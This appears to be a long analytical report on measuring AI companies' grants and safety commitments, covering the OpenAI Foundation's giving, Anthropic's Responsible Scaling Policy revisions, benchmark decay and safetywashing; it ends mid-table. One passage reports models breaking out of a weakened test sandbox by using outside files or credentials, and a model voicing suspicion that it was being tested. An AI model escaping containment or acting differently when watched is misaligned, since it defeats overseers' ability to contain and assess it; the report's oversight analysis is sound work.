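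## Measuring grants and other public-interest programmes

Grant programmes are much easier to evaluate than safety work because they have identifiable recipients, and usually many similar people or organisations that received nothing. An evaluator with the list of applicants can find out what happened to those who didn't get a grant and compare them with those who did. No such comparison is possible for OpenAI's safety team, because nobody can observe a second OpenAI that never had one. The results of grants are also often common enough to count and appear within a few years.

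La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of the company to a new fund for the public good. The fund would have $100 billion if investors valued Anthropic at $2 trillion. Together, the fund, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI and Elon Musk's pledge of SpaceX shares could be worth almost $300 billion, more than three times the assets of the Gates Foundation. Neither Anthropic nor the OpenAI Foundation had published detailed plans for these funds.

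### From money spent to additional results

Imagine a company that spends $30 million on career advice for 100,000 people who have lost their jobs. It can truthfully announce that it reached 100,000 people at $300 each. To find out what the money achieved, an evaluator would:

1. Write down how the programme is meant to work, as a chain of steps. People sign up, get advice, apply for more suitable jobs and find work sooner. If the programme fails, the chain helps to show where.
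2. Choose the outcome before the launch, such as being in paid work six months after signing up. Otherwise the company can measure ten outcomes and report the one that improved.
3. Build a comparison group of similar people who don't get the advice.
4. Subtract the comparison group's result from the participants' result.
5. Divide the full cost by the number of additional results.

The third step is the hardest, and there are three common ways to do it. One is a lottery. If 150,000 people apply for the 100,000 places, the company can choose among them at random, so that only luck separates the people who get advice from those who don't. A lottery is arguably fairer than first come, first served, though some people object to drawing lots for help.

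If a programme can take everyone eventually but not all at once, the company can start it in different towns at different times, in random order, and compare the first towns with those still waiting. This only captures effects that appear before the last town joins. If the company has already fixed an eligibility limit, say an income of $40,000, an evaluator can compare people just below the limit with people just above it. The two groups should be very similar, but the result may not hold for people far from the limit.

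Suppose now that 70% of the participants would have had equivalent help anyway, for example from a public employment office, and that 10% of the rest find a job because of the programme. Then

$$100{,}000 \times (1 - 0.70) \times 0.10 = 3{,}000 \text{ additional jobs}, \qquad \frac{\$30{,}000{,}000}{3{,}000} = \$10{,}000 \text{ each.}$$

The cost per additional job is more than 30 times the cost per person reached. It depends heavily on additionality, here the share of the help that people would not have had anyway:

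| Share who would have had equivalent help anyway | Additional jobs | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | $6,000 |
| 70% | 3,000 | $10,000 |
| 90% | 1,000 | $30,000 |

Nobody can observe that share directly, and participants are bad at guessing what they would have done otherwise. A lottery makes the guess unnecessary, because the people who lose the draw show what happens without the programme, and many of them will still go to the employment office. If 23% of the winners and 20% of the losers have a job after six months, the programme raised employment by three percentage points, or 3,000 jobs among 100,000 people. An evaluator needs about 2,900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, which a programme of this size can easily supply.

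A lottery for job advice can still mislead if the winners take jobs that the losers would otherwise have got. The programme then looks effective although it has only changed who is unemployed. To check for this, the evaluator can offer advice to most jobseekers in some towns and to few or none in others, then compare total employment between the two groups of towns.

These methods suit research grants less well. A grant for Alzheimer's research may produce nothing for ten years and then lead to a drug, and a funder may make only 20 such grants. An evaluator can still learn something early by following rejected applicants. If most of them found money elsewhere and did the same work, much of the funded work would probably have happened without the grants.

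### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

The OpenAI Foundation is a good test case because it is rich and has made specific promises. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's latest tax filing. The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with shares and rights to shares in OpenAI worth about $167 billion. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

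That figure matches the OpenAI Foundation's own account. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to 208 community organisations in December 2025. The Foundation then gave another $9.5 million to complete the fund's first $50 million, and committed a further $50 million for 2026. Because the Foundation is the source of both figures, an auditor would also want bank records or confirmation from the recipients.

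The largest near-term promise dates from 24 March 2026, when the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. He explained that this includes early investments towards an earlier $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience, which means helping society cope with the risks of AI, so an auditor shouldn't add the two sums together. The promise covers medical research, AI resilience and community programmes as well as help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, although the headline of Beaty's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026) suggests that the whole billion is for those workers. La Nación reports that the Foundation set aside $250 million in May for AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

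By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing. The Foundation has kept its promise more than three months early if "invest" means approve grants, but if it means pay them, the promise is not yet due. It would be reasonable to count signed grant agreements, because funders often pay for long projects in instalments.

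Critics think the Foundation is giving too slowly. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers from two advocacy groups, points out that $1 billion is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets, while American law requires private foundations to distribute 5% a year. The Foundation is not legally a private foundation, so the rule doesn't apply. At the valuation in the tax filing, 5% would be about $8.4 billion.

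The OpenAI Foundation's defence is that it is new. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and in August it described its team as still small and advertised more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. Its wealth is also concentrated in one company, so it can't spend most of it without selling shares. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* reports that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of critics, is pressing it to sell shares and diversify in case an AI bubble bursts.

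A handful of people who had to give away $8 billion in their first year would probably have funded many projects that didn't need the money. But Sam Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have what he would call artificial general intelligence inside the company by the end of 2026. If he is anywhere near right, the critics have a strong case that money to help society prepare is worth more now than in ten years.

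It is too early to know whether the grants work, and the speed of giving isn't evidence either way. None of the ten latest announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's website in early November mentions an evaluation in its title, but most of the grants were less than a year old. Outside charity ratings don't measure the effect of grants either. Charity Navigator gives the Foundation full marks for things that are useful to an auditor, such as having financial statements and a record-keeping policy.

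An evaluator could study the effect of the People-First AI Fund because nearly 3,000 organisations applied to its first open call and only 208 received grants in the first wave. If the Foundation scored the applications, the evaluator could compare organisations just above the funding cutoff with those just below it. Choosing an outcome is difficult because the money was unrestricted and the recipients do very different things, but total income would work for all of them. The average grant was about $195,000, so if recipients' income rose by an average of only $100,000 relative to the comparison group, other donors had probably cut back. In a future round, the Foundation could choose by lottery among applications it considers about equally good.

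Some recipients already report something close to an outcome. Dollar For, which received money in the second wave, helps low-income Americans apply to have their hospital bills forgiven. It has supported more than 47,000 patients and eliminated over $150 million in debt, about $3,200 per patient, and hopes to reach $1 billion with the help of AI. The face value of the debt probably overstates the benefit, because hospitals would never have collected some of it and some patients would have found the forgiveness schemes on their own. The Foundation can also take credit only for what its grant adds to Dollar For's existing work.

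### What the attorneys general can enforce

In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritised safety. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan.

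Most of the agreed terms concern control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt the release of a model. The company must give the Foundation staff and resources at no cost, and must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission. None of the terms listed in Not For Private Gain sets a minimum for giving or requires anyone to check whether the grants achieve anything. The Foundation's compliance with these terms therefore does not show whether its grants are effective.

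The two attorneys general monitor the agreements. They meet regularly with the leaders of the Foundation and the company, and must receive 21 days' notice of certain major changes. They can also retain experts at the Foundation's expense. This power is useful because the state chooses the expert and the Foundation can't stop the payment, but it might not extend to evaluating grants, since the agreements set no standard for them.

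In September 2026 Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 terms, using public information:

| Assessment | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation appoints the company's directors; its safety committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Charitable assets stay in California; leaders meet the attorneys general |
| Partially compliant | 1 | The company reduces risks to teenagers and others |
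| Uncertain | 1 | Independent directors run three board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Only the mission counts in safety decisions; the Foundation gets enough staff and resources |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director sits only on the Foundation's board; the company publishes its first annual report |

OpenAI has since met the term on the second director by appointing Paul Christiano. "Presumed compliant" mostly means the reviewers saw no public sign of a breach, so an auditor should write "not verified" for those eight terms until someone has checked the records.

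The safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance, so it has real power. But its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone on the Foundation's staff works on overseeing the company.

*OpenAI Report Card*, published a month later, is harsher. It criticises OpenAI for dropping references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rates the company as compliant on keeping its mission unchanged because it found no changes since the restructuring. The two reviews may agree on the facts but use different baselines, so an auditor would have to set the baseline date before deciding whether the mission had changed.

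Not For Private Gain also raises a good question about additionality. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft were also founding partners but appeared to pay from corporate funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have paid for its own membership, the Foundation's contribution saved the company money and provided no additional help to workers. The company's budget from before the Foundation joined could show whether it had planned to pay.

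California has shown that it is willing to act against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 it sued the company, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The case concerns safety and relies on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices, so even a clear victory for the state would provide no evidence about the grants.

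### Weather forecasts for 100 million farmers

One of the Foundation's grants has a clear enough goal to show how an evaluation might work. In September 2026 the Foundation announced $60 million for six organisations that will help governments deliver AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to small farmers in Asia and East Africa. The goal is to reach 100 million farmers over three years, which works out to 60 cents of grant money per farmer.

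This grant depends on at least four conditions. The forecast has to be accurate, it has to reach the farmer in time, the farmer has to act on it, for example by delaying planting, and the change has to raise the farmer's income. The target of 100 million covers only the second condition. In *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, however, the OpenAI Foundation makes a better case than most donors do. It cites randomised trials, plans impact evaluations and admits that there is still a lot to learn about what works.

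The trial results are encouraging but uneven. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025) describes a Colombian trial in which text messages about weather and prices cut farmers' labour costs by over $103 each, though the estimate is imprecise. Similar messages had no effect on farmers' behaviour in the Indian state of Maharashtra. The Innovation Commission puts the benefits at up to $141 per farmer. The commission is based at the University of Chicago, which receives part of the Foundation's $60 million, but it reported the disappointing results as well as the good ones. A separate review, Rethink Priorities' *Better weather forecasting*, finds "some evidence" that forecasts improve yields and income.

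Because the grant costs so little per farmer, it could be good value even if few farmers benefit. Suppose that 70% of the 100 million farmers would have had a similar forecast anyway, and that 10% of the rest act on the new one. The $60 million grant would then come to $20 for each of the three million additional farmers who act, so an average gain of more than $20 would cover it. An evaluator should also include the money governments will spend on delivering the forecasts.

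Farmers share information, so an evaluator should compare whole villages or districts rather than neighbouring farmers. The organisations can't reach 100 million farmers at once, so they could ask governments to choose at random which districts start first. This would cost very little, but it can only be done before the launch.

According to Observer's *Bill Gates Is Spending $1 Billion* (2026), Google and the Gates Foundation are backing a $100 million initiative that aims to reach 200 million small farmers in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. The initiative and the OpenAI Foundation both support Digital Green, a nonprofit whose FarmerChat app gives farmers advice, so each funder could count the same farmer in its total. There is further overlap in India, where fundsforNGOs reports that one of Google's weather models helped to power the University of Chicago's monsoon forecasts. An auditor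 should ask every funder which districts it works in and when it started, and credit the funders jointly where they overlap.

The trials in Colombia and Maharashtra are also relevant to Google's initiative, which sends farmers weather information too. They are evidence that such a programme can work or fail, but they can't show what Google's has achieved because they tested other messages in other places.

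### Free products and credits

AI companies often give away their own products. In May 2026 Anthropic and the Gates Foundation announced a four-year, $200 million partnership on health, education and economic mobility. Observer describes it as a mix of grants, technical support and credits for using Claude. An auditor should first ask how much of the total is cash.

The rest is hard to value. Take a charity that receives credits with a list price of $1 million:

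| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| List price of all the credits | $1,000,000 |
| List price of the 60% the charity uses before they expire | $600,000 |
| The company's cost of supplying those, at 30% of list price | $180,000 |
| The most the charity would have paid for them | $200,000 |

The company will probably announce the first figure. The third is best for calculating the cost per additional result, because it measures what the company gave up. The fourth measures what the gift is worth to the charity, which would have been better off with $250,000 in cash. If the company won't disclose its costs, the auditor can at least report cash and credits separately and exclude unused credits.

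A company can also use free products to find customers. To look for signs of this, an auditor can ask whether recipients were free to choose a competitor's model, what they will have to pay when the credits run out, and whether the sales team helped choose the recipients. The auditor should also record the share of recipients who later become paying customers. Recipients can still benefit from a programme that brings in customers, but the company should count part of its cost as marketing.

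Cash grants can raise the same question. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* explains that FarmerChat runs on OpenAI's models, so some of the OpenAI Foundation's money could return to OpenAI as fees. The amount may be small, since Digital Green says it uses a smaller model to keep costs down. An auditor could check the invoices. Money from the People-First AI Fund's unrestricted grants is less likely to return to OpenAI, because recipients can spend it on rent or on a competitor's AI.

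A company can also let somebody else choose the recipients. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI announced $5 million, plus access to its models and computing power, for a Simons Foundation programme to help mathematicians check and build on results produced by AI. Antena 3's *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat* reports that the gift followed an outcry among mathematicians over OpenAI's own results, including an accusation of plagiarism; OpenAI denies having seen the work in question. The Simons Foundation awards the money, and the mathematicians benefit just as much even if OpenAI wanted to repair its reputation, as it may well have. OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts. An evaluator could count how many of them mathematicians have checked by a fixed date, then estimate how many they would have checked without the money.

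## Keeping the record comparable for ten years or more

Some of the results AI companies promise, such as new drugs or a safer industry, will take ten years or more to judge. Over that time, the companies will rewrite their promises and replace their products, the tests will stop being useful, and the organisation measuring the results may close. Each of these problems has a remedy, but most of the remedies only work if somebody sets them up in the first year.

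### The promise

Anthropic published eight versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and May 2026. Anthropic lists them with their dates, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the most important changes:

| Version | In force from | Change that matters to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Implies a pause if safeguards are inadequate, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
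| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Widens the exception to cover rivals that lack equivalent safeguards; extends the interval between tests from three months to six |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the threshold for AI that automates AI research in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that security must withstand |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Drops the pledge to pause; introduces regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals |
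| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee Anthropic, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

The biggest change came in version 3.0, which dropped Anthropic's commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies this mainly on the grounds that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had often been unable to tell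 whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that a single company might find some of the stronger safeguards impossible to implement alone. Williams and Freund add that if crossing a threshold triggers an expensive pause, a company has a reason not to admit crossing it.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some now consider AI companies' safety promises worthless. The exception in the earlier versions is a partial defence, but Williams and Freund note that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was binding. They also worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules. Even so, they came to view the new version fairly positively, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

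Someone who audits Anthropic in 2033 will need to know which of these promises applied when. A public register of commitments can provide this. For each version, it should contain the full text, the dates it was published and took effect, who approved it, and which parts became stronger or weaker. The auditor then judges each decision by the version in force that day. For example, Anthropic once finished a round of tests three days after the three-month limit in version 1.0, and version 2.0 then extended the limit to six months. The register should record a small breach, even though version 2.0 would have allowed the same delay a few weeks later.

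If the register judges conduct only by the version in force, a company could earn a perfect record by rewriting every promise just before breaking it. The register therefore needs a second column that compares the current wording with the wording at the start of the study. An entry might read "kept, but much weaker than in 2023". A notice period would also help. Anthropic's policy allows a new version to take effect on the day it is published, but the register could hold a company to the old wording for another 90 days whenever it weakens a promise.

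The register should also record good conduct that nobody promised. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that in November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge to pause, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay is evidence about how Anthropic behaves, but it can't count as a kept promise.

Companies can usefully keep part of the record themselves. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, target date and outcome of former safety goals. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal system that finds ways round Anthropic's safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic reported completing it on 6 October, almost three months early. But Anthropic also sets the goals and grades its own progress.

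A company's own archive can miss important changes too. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Zinner noticed the change by comparing three dated versions of one paragraph. The October version warned that Anthropic might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened, and the next version added that this had already occurred. An outside body should therefore keep the register and include regulatory filings and related policies in it.

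The same case shows why the exact wording of a threshold matters. Under version 2.2, a model met the first research threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. By November, Anthropic could consider the threshold met if it expected AI to help double the pace of progress, and it based its decision on expected future models. A chart with a single line labelled "research threshold reached" would combine two different events.

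### The measure

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from open-source software projects. OpenAI launched it on 13 August 2024 (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024), partly to track how well models could act on their own, which the company's safety framework treated as a risk. OpenAI abandoned it about 18 months later, on 23 February 2026 (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

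The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests, which rejected correct solutions. That makes

$$500 \times 0.276 \times 0.594 \approx 82 \text{ faulty problems.}$$

If correct solutions failed on all 82, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%, so faults in the test could explain most of the gap between 80.9% and 100%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems during training, so part of the 80.9% may have come from memorisation.

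Scores can also shift when the test stays the same. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that it runs 484 of the 500 problems and significantly upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. A better scaffold, the software that lets a model read files and run code, can raise the score of an unchanged model. A long study should therefore archive the scaffold, the time limits and the exact list of problems with each score.

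When a test wears out, an evaluator can connect it to its replacement by linking, which means running both tests on the same models. Suppose that three models score 50, 60 and 70 on the old test and 20, 35 and 50 on the new one. The scores fit a straight line:

$$\text{new score} = 1.5 \times \text{old score} - 55$$

A model that scored 64 on the old test and can no longer be run would probably have scored about 41 on the new one. Real scores would scatter around the line fitted to them, so the evaluator should use many more than three models, from several companies, and report a margin of error. The evaluator also has to do this while the old test still distinguishes between models. If the three models had scored 98, 99 and 99 on it, their scores would be too close together to fit a reliable line.

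Linking cannot correct old scores that were wrong. If models had memorised some of the answers, their scores stay inflated after conversion to the new scale. Linking also fails if the new test measures a different skill, because two models with the same old score may then get very different new ones.

Linking also cannot help when models behave differently because they recognise a test. Anthropic ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that is supposed to contain the model. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Some of this fall is probably real progress. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it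 was being tested than other recent Claude models did. These figures don't show how much of the fall would also occur in real use.

An evaluator can protect part of a test by keeping some questions sealed from the start and using a fresh batch in each round. The batches must be similar in difficulty, so the evaluator can write all the questions at once and assign them to batches at random. Sealed questions can still become too easy, as Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research ability had by August 2026, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The sealed set should therefore include some questions that no current model can answer.

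### The product

An AI model will usually be replaced before a study of it ends. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its last quarter. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial on biological risk, but says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

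Some results about a withdrawn model can still be useful. If an old model gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task, its successors can probably do so too unless safeguards stop them. Reassuring results go out of date much sooner, because a newer model may well be able to do what the old one couldn't. Success rates for safeguards don't carry over to newer models either.

Findings about the company last longer. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers, for example, will still be evidence about its internal checks after every model involved has been retired. Findings about people can last too. If pupils taught with a 2027 chatbot still read better in 2037, the teaching had a lasting effect, although researchers couldn't use a study of that chatbot to predict the size of a 2037 chatbot's effect.

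The study should follow a role that successive models fill, such as "the most capable model the company offers to the public on 1 March". The evaluator tests whichever model fills the role each year, and the company keeps runnable copies of the old models so that someone can run later tests on them and link the results across years. The study should follow the most capable internal model separately, because it can be far more capable than the public one.

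### The institution

The organisation that does the measuring needs ten years of funding and a way to keep getting evidence. The funding can come from an endowment, a multi-year levy on AI companies or a budget set by law.

An endowment is the hardest to take away. If it earns 4% a year after inflation, $50 million pays for $2 million of work every year indefinitely. A fund that only has to last ten years needs much less:

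$$\$2\text{ million} \times \frac{1 - 1.04^{-10}}{0.04} \approx \$16\text{ million}$$

But an endowed institute cannot make a company cooperate, and its trustees may lose interest in the original question. A levy can raise more and grow with the industry, but a company that fails or leaves the market stops paying, perhaps just when its records become most interesting. A statutory mandate is the only one of the three that can compel companies to hand over evidence, but it is exposed to politics. The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and given a different emphasis less than two years after its founding.

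Funding works best when a small endowment pays for the register and archive, which are cheap to keep, and a levy pays for the expensive tests. A law should provide the right to see records. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal requirements for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. A duty to preserve the evidence for ten years would fit easily into such a law.

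### Who keeps the logs

An auditor in year ten will need records from year one. Anthropic's policy includes a plan to collect logs of all its critical AI development activities in one place and have AI search them for problems. These logs would be an excellent source, but as long as only Anthropic holds them, it or a new owner can delete them.

A third party, such as a university archive, could hold an encrypted copy of the company's logs. For logs too large or too secret to copy, the company could deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. An auditor can later recalculate the hash and compare it with the deposited one to confirm that the file is unchanged. A hash doesn't prevent deletion, so the company would also need to be required to keep the file.

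The company, the auditor and the custodian should agree at the start when the archive may be opened. Reasonable conditions would be:

- a fixed date, such as three years after the deposit, for evidence that was commercially sensitive
- a serious incident that the records could help to explain
- an order from a court or regulator
- the company's bankruptcy, sale or closure
- a well-founded suspicion that an earlier audit was wrong

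Someone also has to decide whether a condition applies. The custodian could split the key among the company, the auditor and a regulator so that opening a file takes any two of them. The company then couldn't block the other two, and neither of them could release its secrets alone. Customers' conversations and model weights should stay out of the archive unless they are specifically needed, because they would be at least as useful to a thief as to an auditor.

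METR's work at Anthropic shows what sealed deposits could add. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its research threshold by July 2026. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. He also notes that the material Anthropic redacted from METR's wider assessment included forecasts of how future models would score. If a custodian held a sealed copy, somebody could open it in 2029 and compare the forecasts with the actual scores. By then the forecasts would be of little use to competitors.

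### Twenty years of following Kenyan schoolchildren

In 1998 a charity began giving deworming pills to pupils at 75 primary schools in Busia, a district in western Kenya. The schools joined in three groups over several years, so pupils at the early schools had two to three more years of treatment than those at the last schools to join. *Twenty-year economic impacts of deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2021) reports that up to 20 years later, those with the extra treatment spent 14% more on consumption and earned 13% more per hour. The estimates are imprecise, and most of the gains went to men and to people who were older when treatment began.

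Little in the early results suggested this. Treated children missed less school but did no better in tests, so an evaluator who measured only test scores would have found no benefit. The groups could still be compared after the last schools joined, because older pupils there could not make up the years of treatment they had missed. A phased launch can therefore sometimes reveal long-term effects as well as short-term ones.

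The researchers needed to find people who had left school, married and moved, some of them abroad. They searched for everyone in the sample, then drew a random subsample of those still missing and searched much harder for them. With invented numbers, if the ordinary search finds 60% and the intensive one finds 60% of its subsample, the effective tracking rate is

$$0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.60 = 0.84.$$

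The study's actual rate was also 84%. This is remarkably high, and equivalent to losing less than 1% of participants a year. A study that loses 10% a year shrinks much faster:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 349$$

Losing people shrinks the sample and can also bias it, because those who disappear may differ from those who stay. Suppose 60% of the 349 people still in the study have a job. If none of the missing 651 has one, the true employment rate is 21%, and if all of them do, it is 86%. With 840 people still in the study, the same calculation gives a range of 50% to 66%. Money spent on finding people in year ten is therefore often better value than a larger sample in year one.

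The Kenyan trial has also been disputed for years. Other researchers reanalysed the original data in 2015, found errors and disagreed about how much they mattered. They could do this because the data still existed and the original team shared it.

### A schedule for ten years

An evaluator could follow a safety framework and a grant programme on the same timetable. Even ten years without a catastrophe would reveal little about the risk of one, so the safety column relies on decisions, tests and forecasts:

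| Year | Safety framework | Grant programme | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Open the register, test all current models, seal the company's forecasts | Draw the lottery, record participants' starting position and contact details | No access to the evidence, or no credible comparison group |
| 1 | Check decisions against the version in force, open one sealed file as a trial run | Count outputs, trace a sample of participants | The programme never started, or hardly anyone uses it |
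| 3 | Score the first forecasts, link any replacement tests | Measure the first outcomes, such as employment | Serious harm, or results that rule out a worthwhile effect |
| 5 | Use a new batch of sealed questions, compare the promises with those of year 0 | Measure outcomes again, calculate the cost per additional result | Over 30% of participants missing despite an intensive search |
| 10 | Open the remaining files that have come due, publish the full history of promises and decisions | Measure final outcomes, publish anonymised data | – |

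Each reason to stop applies only to the part of the study it affects. The evaluator should write down the stopping rules in year 0, since a funder who dislikes the early results may otherwise find a reason to end the work. The rule about a worthwhile effect should cover only outcomes expected by year 3. A broader rule would have ended the Kenyan study because of its test scores.

The study should continue even if the company closes. Former participants can still answer questions, and former employees may speak more freely. The custodian could also open the files.

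## Telling safety work from reputation management

A reputation for safety is worth money to an AI company. It helps the company win cautious customers, hire researchers who worry about AI, and persuade lawmakers not to regulate it. The company gets these benefits as long as people believe its safety work is good, and convincing them can cost much less than doing the work.

### What safetywashing means

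In 2022 two writers on online AI safety forums separately proposed the word "safetywashing". They modelled it on "greenwashing", which means making a company or product look more environmentally friendly than it is. The usual example is the hotel sign that asks guests to reuse towels for the planet's sake, which also cuts the hotel's laundry bill. The signs probably do save some water, though, so work done for selfish reasons can still be useful.

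An auditor should define safetywashing as work that adds little or nothing to safety but that the company presents as a contribution to it. The auditor can check this by testing the work and reading the announcement. The definition should leave out motives because they are much harder to establish, and a large company rarely has only one.

Suppose a company hears that a newspaper is about to criticise it, and starts paying outsiders to find ways round its safeguards. They find 30, and the company closes 25. It acted for publicity, but its model is now harder to misuse. This is safetywashing only if the company claims to have closed all 30.

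Sincere people can also do work that achieves nothing. Suppose a team spends two years on a method for detecting when a model lies, and a careful test then shows that the method does no better than chance. The research isn't safetywashing, because research often fails and a published failure saves other people time. But if the company lists the detector among its safeguards, the listing is safetywashing even if everyone involved believes in the detector. The auditor should record what the company knew when it made the claim, because a claim made before the test was premature, and repeating it afterwards is much worse.

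The hardest case is capability research that a company describes as safety research. A company might train its model to follow instructions more accurately and call this alignment. Such a model will misunderstand people less often, but it is also a better product, and it will follow a criminal's instructions more accurately. The auditor has to estimate how much safer the model is than other models of the same ability, for example with the correlation test that Ren and colleagues developed for benchmarks. If it is hardly any safer, the company should call the work product development.

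The definition doesn't cover misleading omissions. A company could do excellent work on political bias, describe it accurately, and say nothing about its weak protection against theft of its models. Each statement would be true, but readers would think the company is safer than it is. An auditor who checks only the claims a company chose to make won't catch this, so the audit report should also list the main risks the company doesn't mention.

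### How companies write about safety

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) studied how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic describe safety to the public. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and collected 75 documents by July 2025. Of these, 38 were updates (such as blog posts about new policies), 28 were opinion pieces and nine were help or research pages.

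The team used critical discourse analysis, which examines how the wording of a text supports somebody's authority. Two members developed a set of labels for recurring themes, such as "developer responsibility", and tested them on random samples. One of them then labelled every document, and the team compared the labelled passages, looking for what the companies left out as well as what they wrote.

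The companies spread responsibility for safety among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but rarely made clear who would answer for actual harm. They also asked for limits on outside control. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law. All three described safety as a never-ending process, which De and colleagues think gives the companies leeway when something goes wrong. The companies also compared their work to safety practices in other industries. Anthropic, for example, mentioned radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft, although governments enforce those practices.

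De and colleagues conclude that this language strengthens the companies' authority and narrows the room for accountability. Their evidence also fits a more charitable reading. In the same documents, the companies support enforceable transparency rules and ask governments to act promptly. AI safety work also does continue after release, because people find new ways to misuse a model. Either a careful or a careless company could publish the sentence "we continue to learn and improve", so analysing the sentence can't show which kind of company wrote it.

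De and colleagues acknowledge that they read only public documents from three companies and that their interpretations don't generalise. They also didn't measure how readers understood the texts. A comparison with an airline or a drug maker would have helped, because any large company might write about safety in this way. For an auditor, the study is most useful as a guide to which sentences need checking. Where a company writes that it "takes responsibility" for something, the auditor can ask who would lose what if it failed.

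### When a false claim pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false claim if it expects to gain more than it loses. Let *G* be the gain from the claim, *p* the chance that somebody exposes it and *L* the loss if they do. The claim pays when

$$G > p \times L.$$

Take a false claim that is worth $50 million because it wins a contract from a customer who insists on a well-tested model. The size of the loss determines how likely exposure must be before the claim stops paying:

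| Loss if exposed | Chance of exposure needed to deter a $50 million claim |
|---|---|
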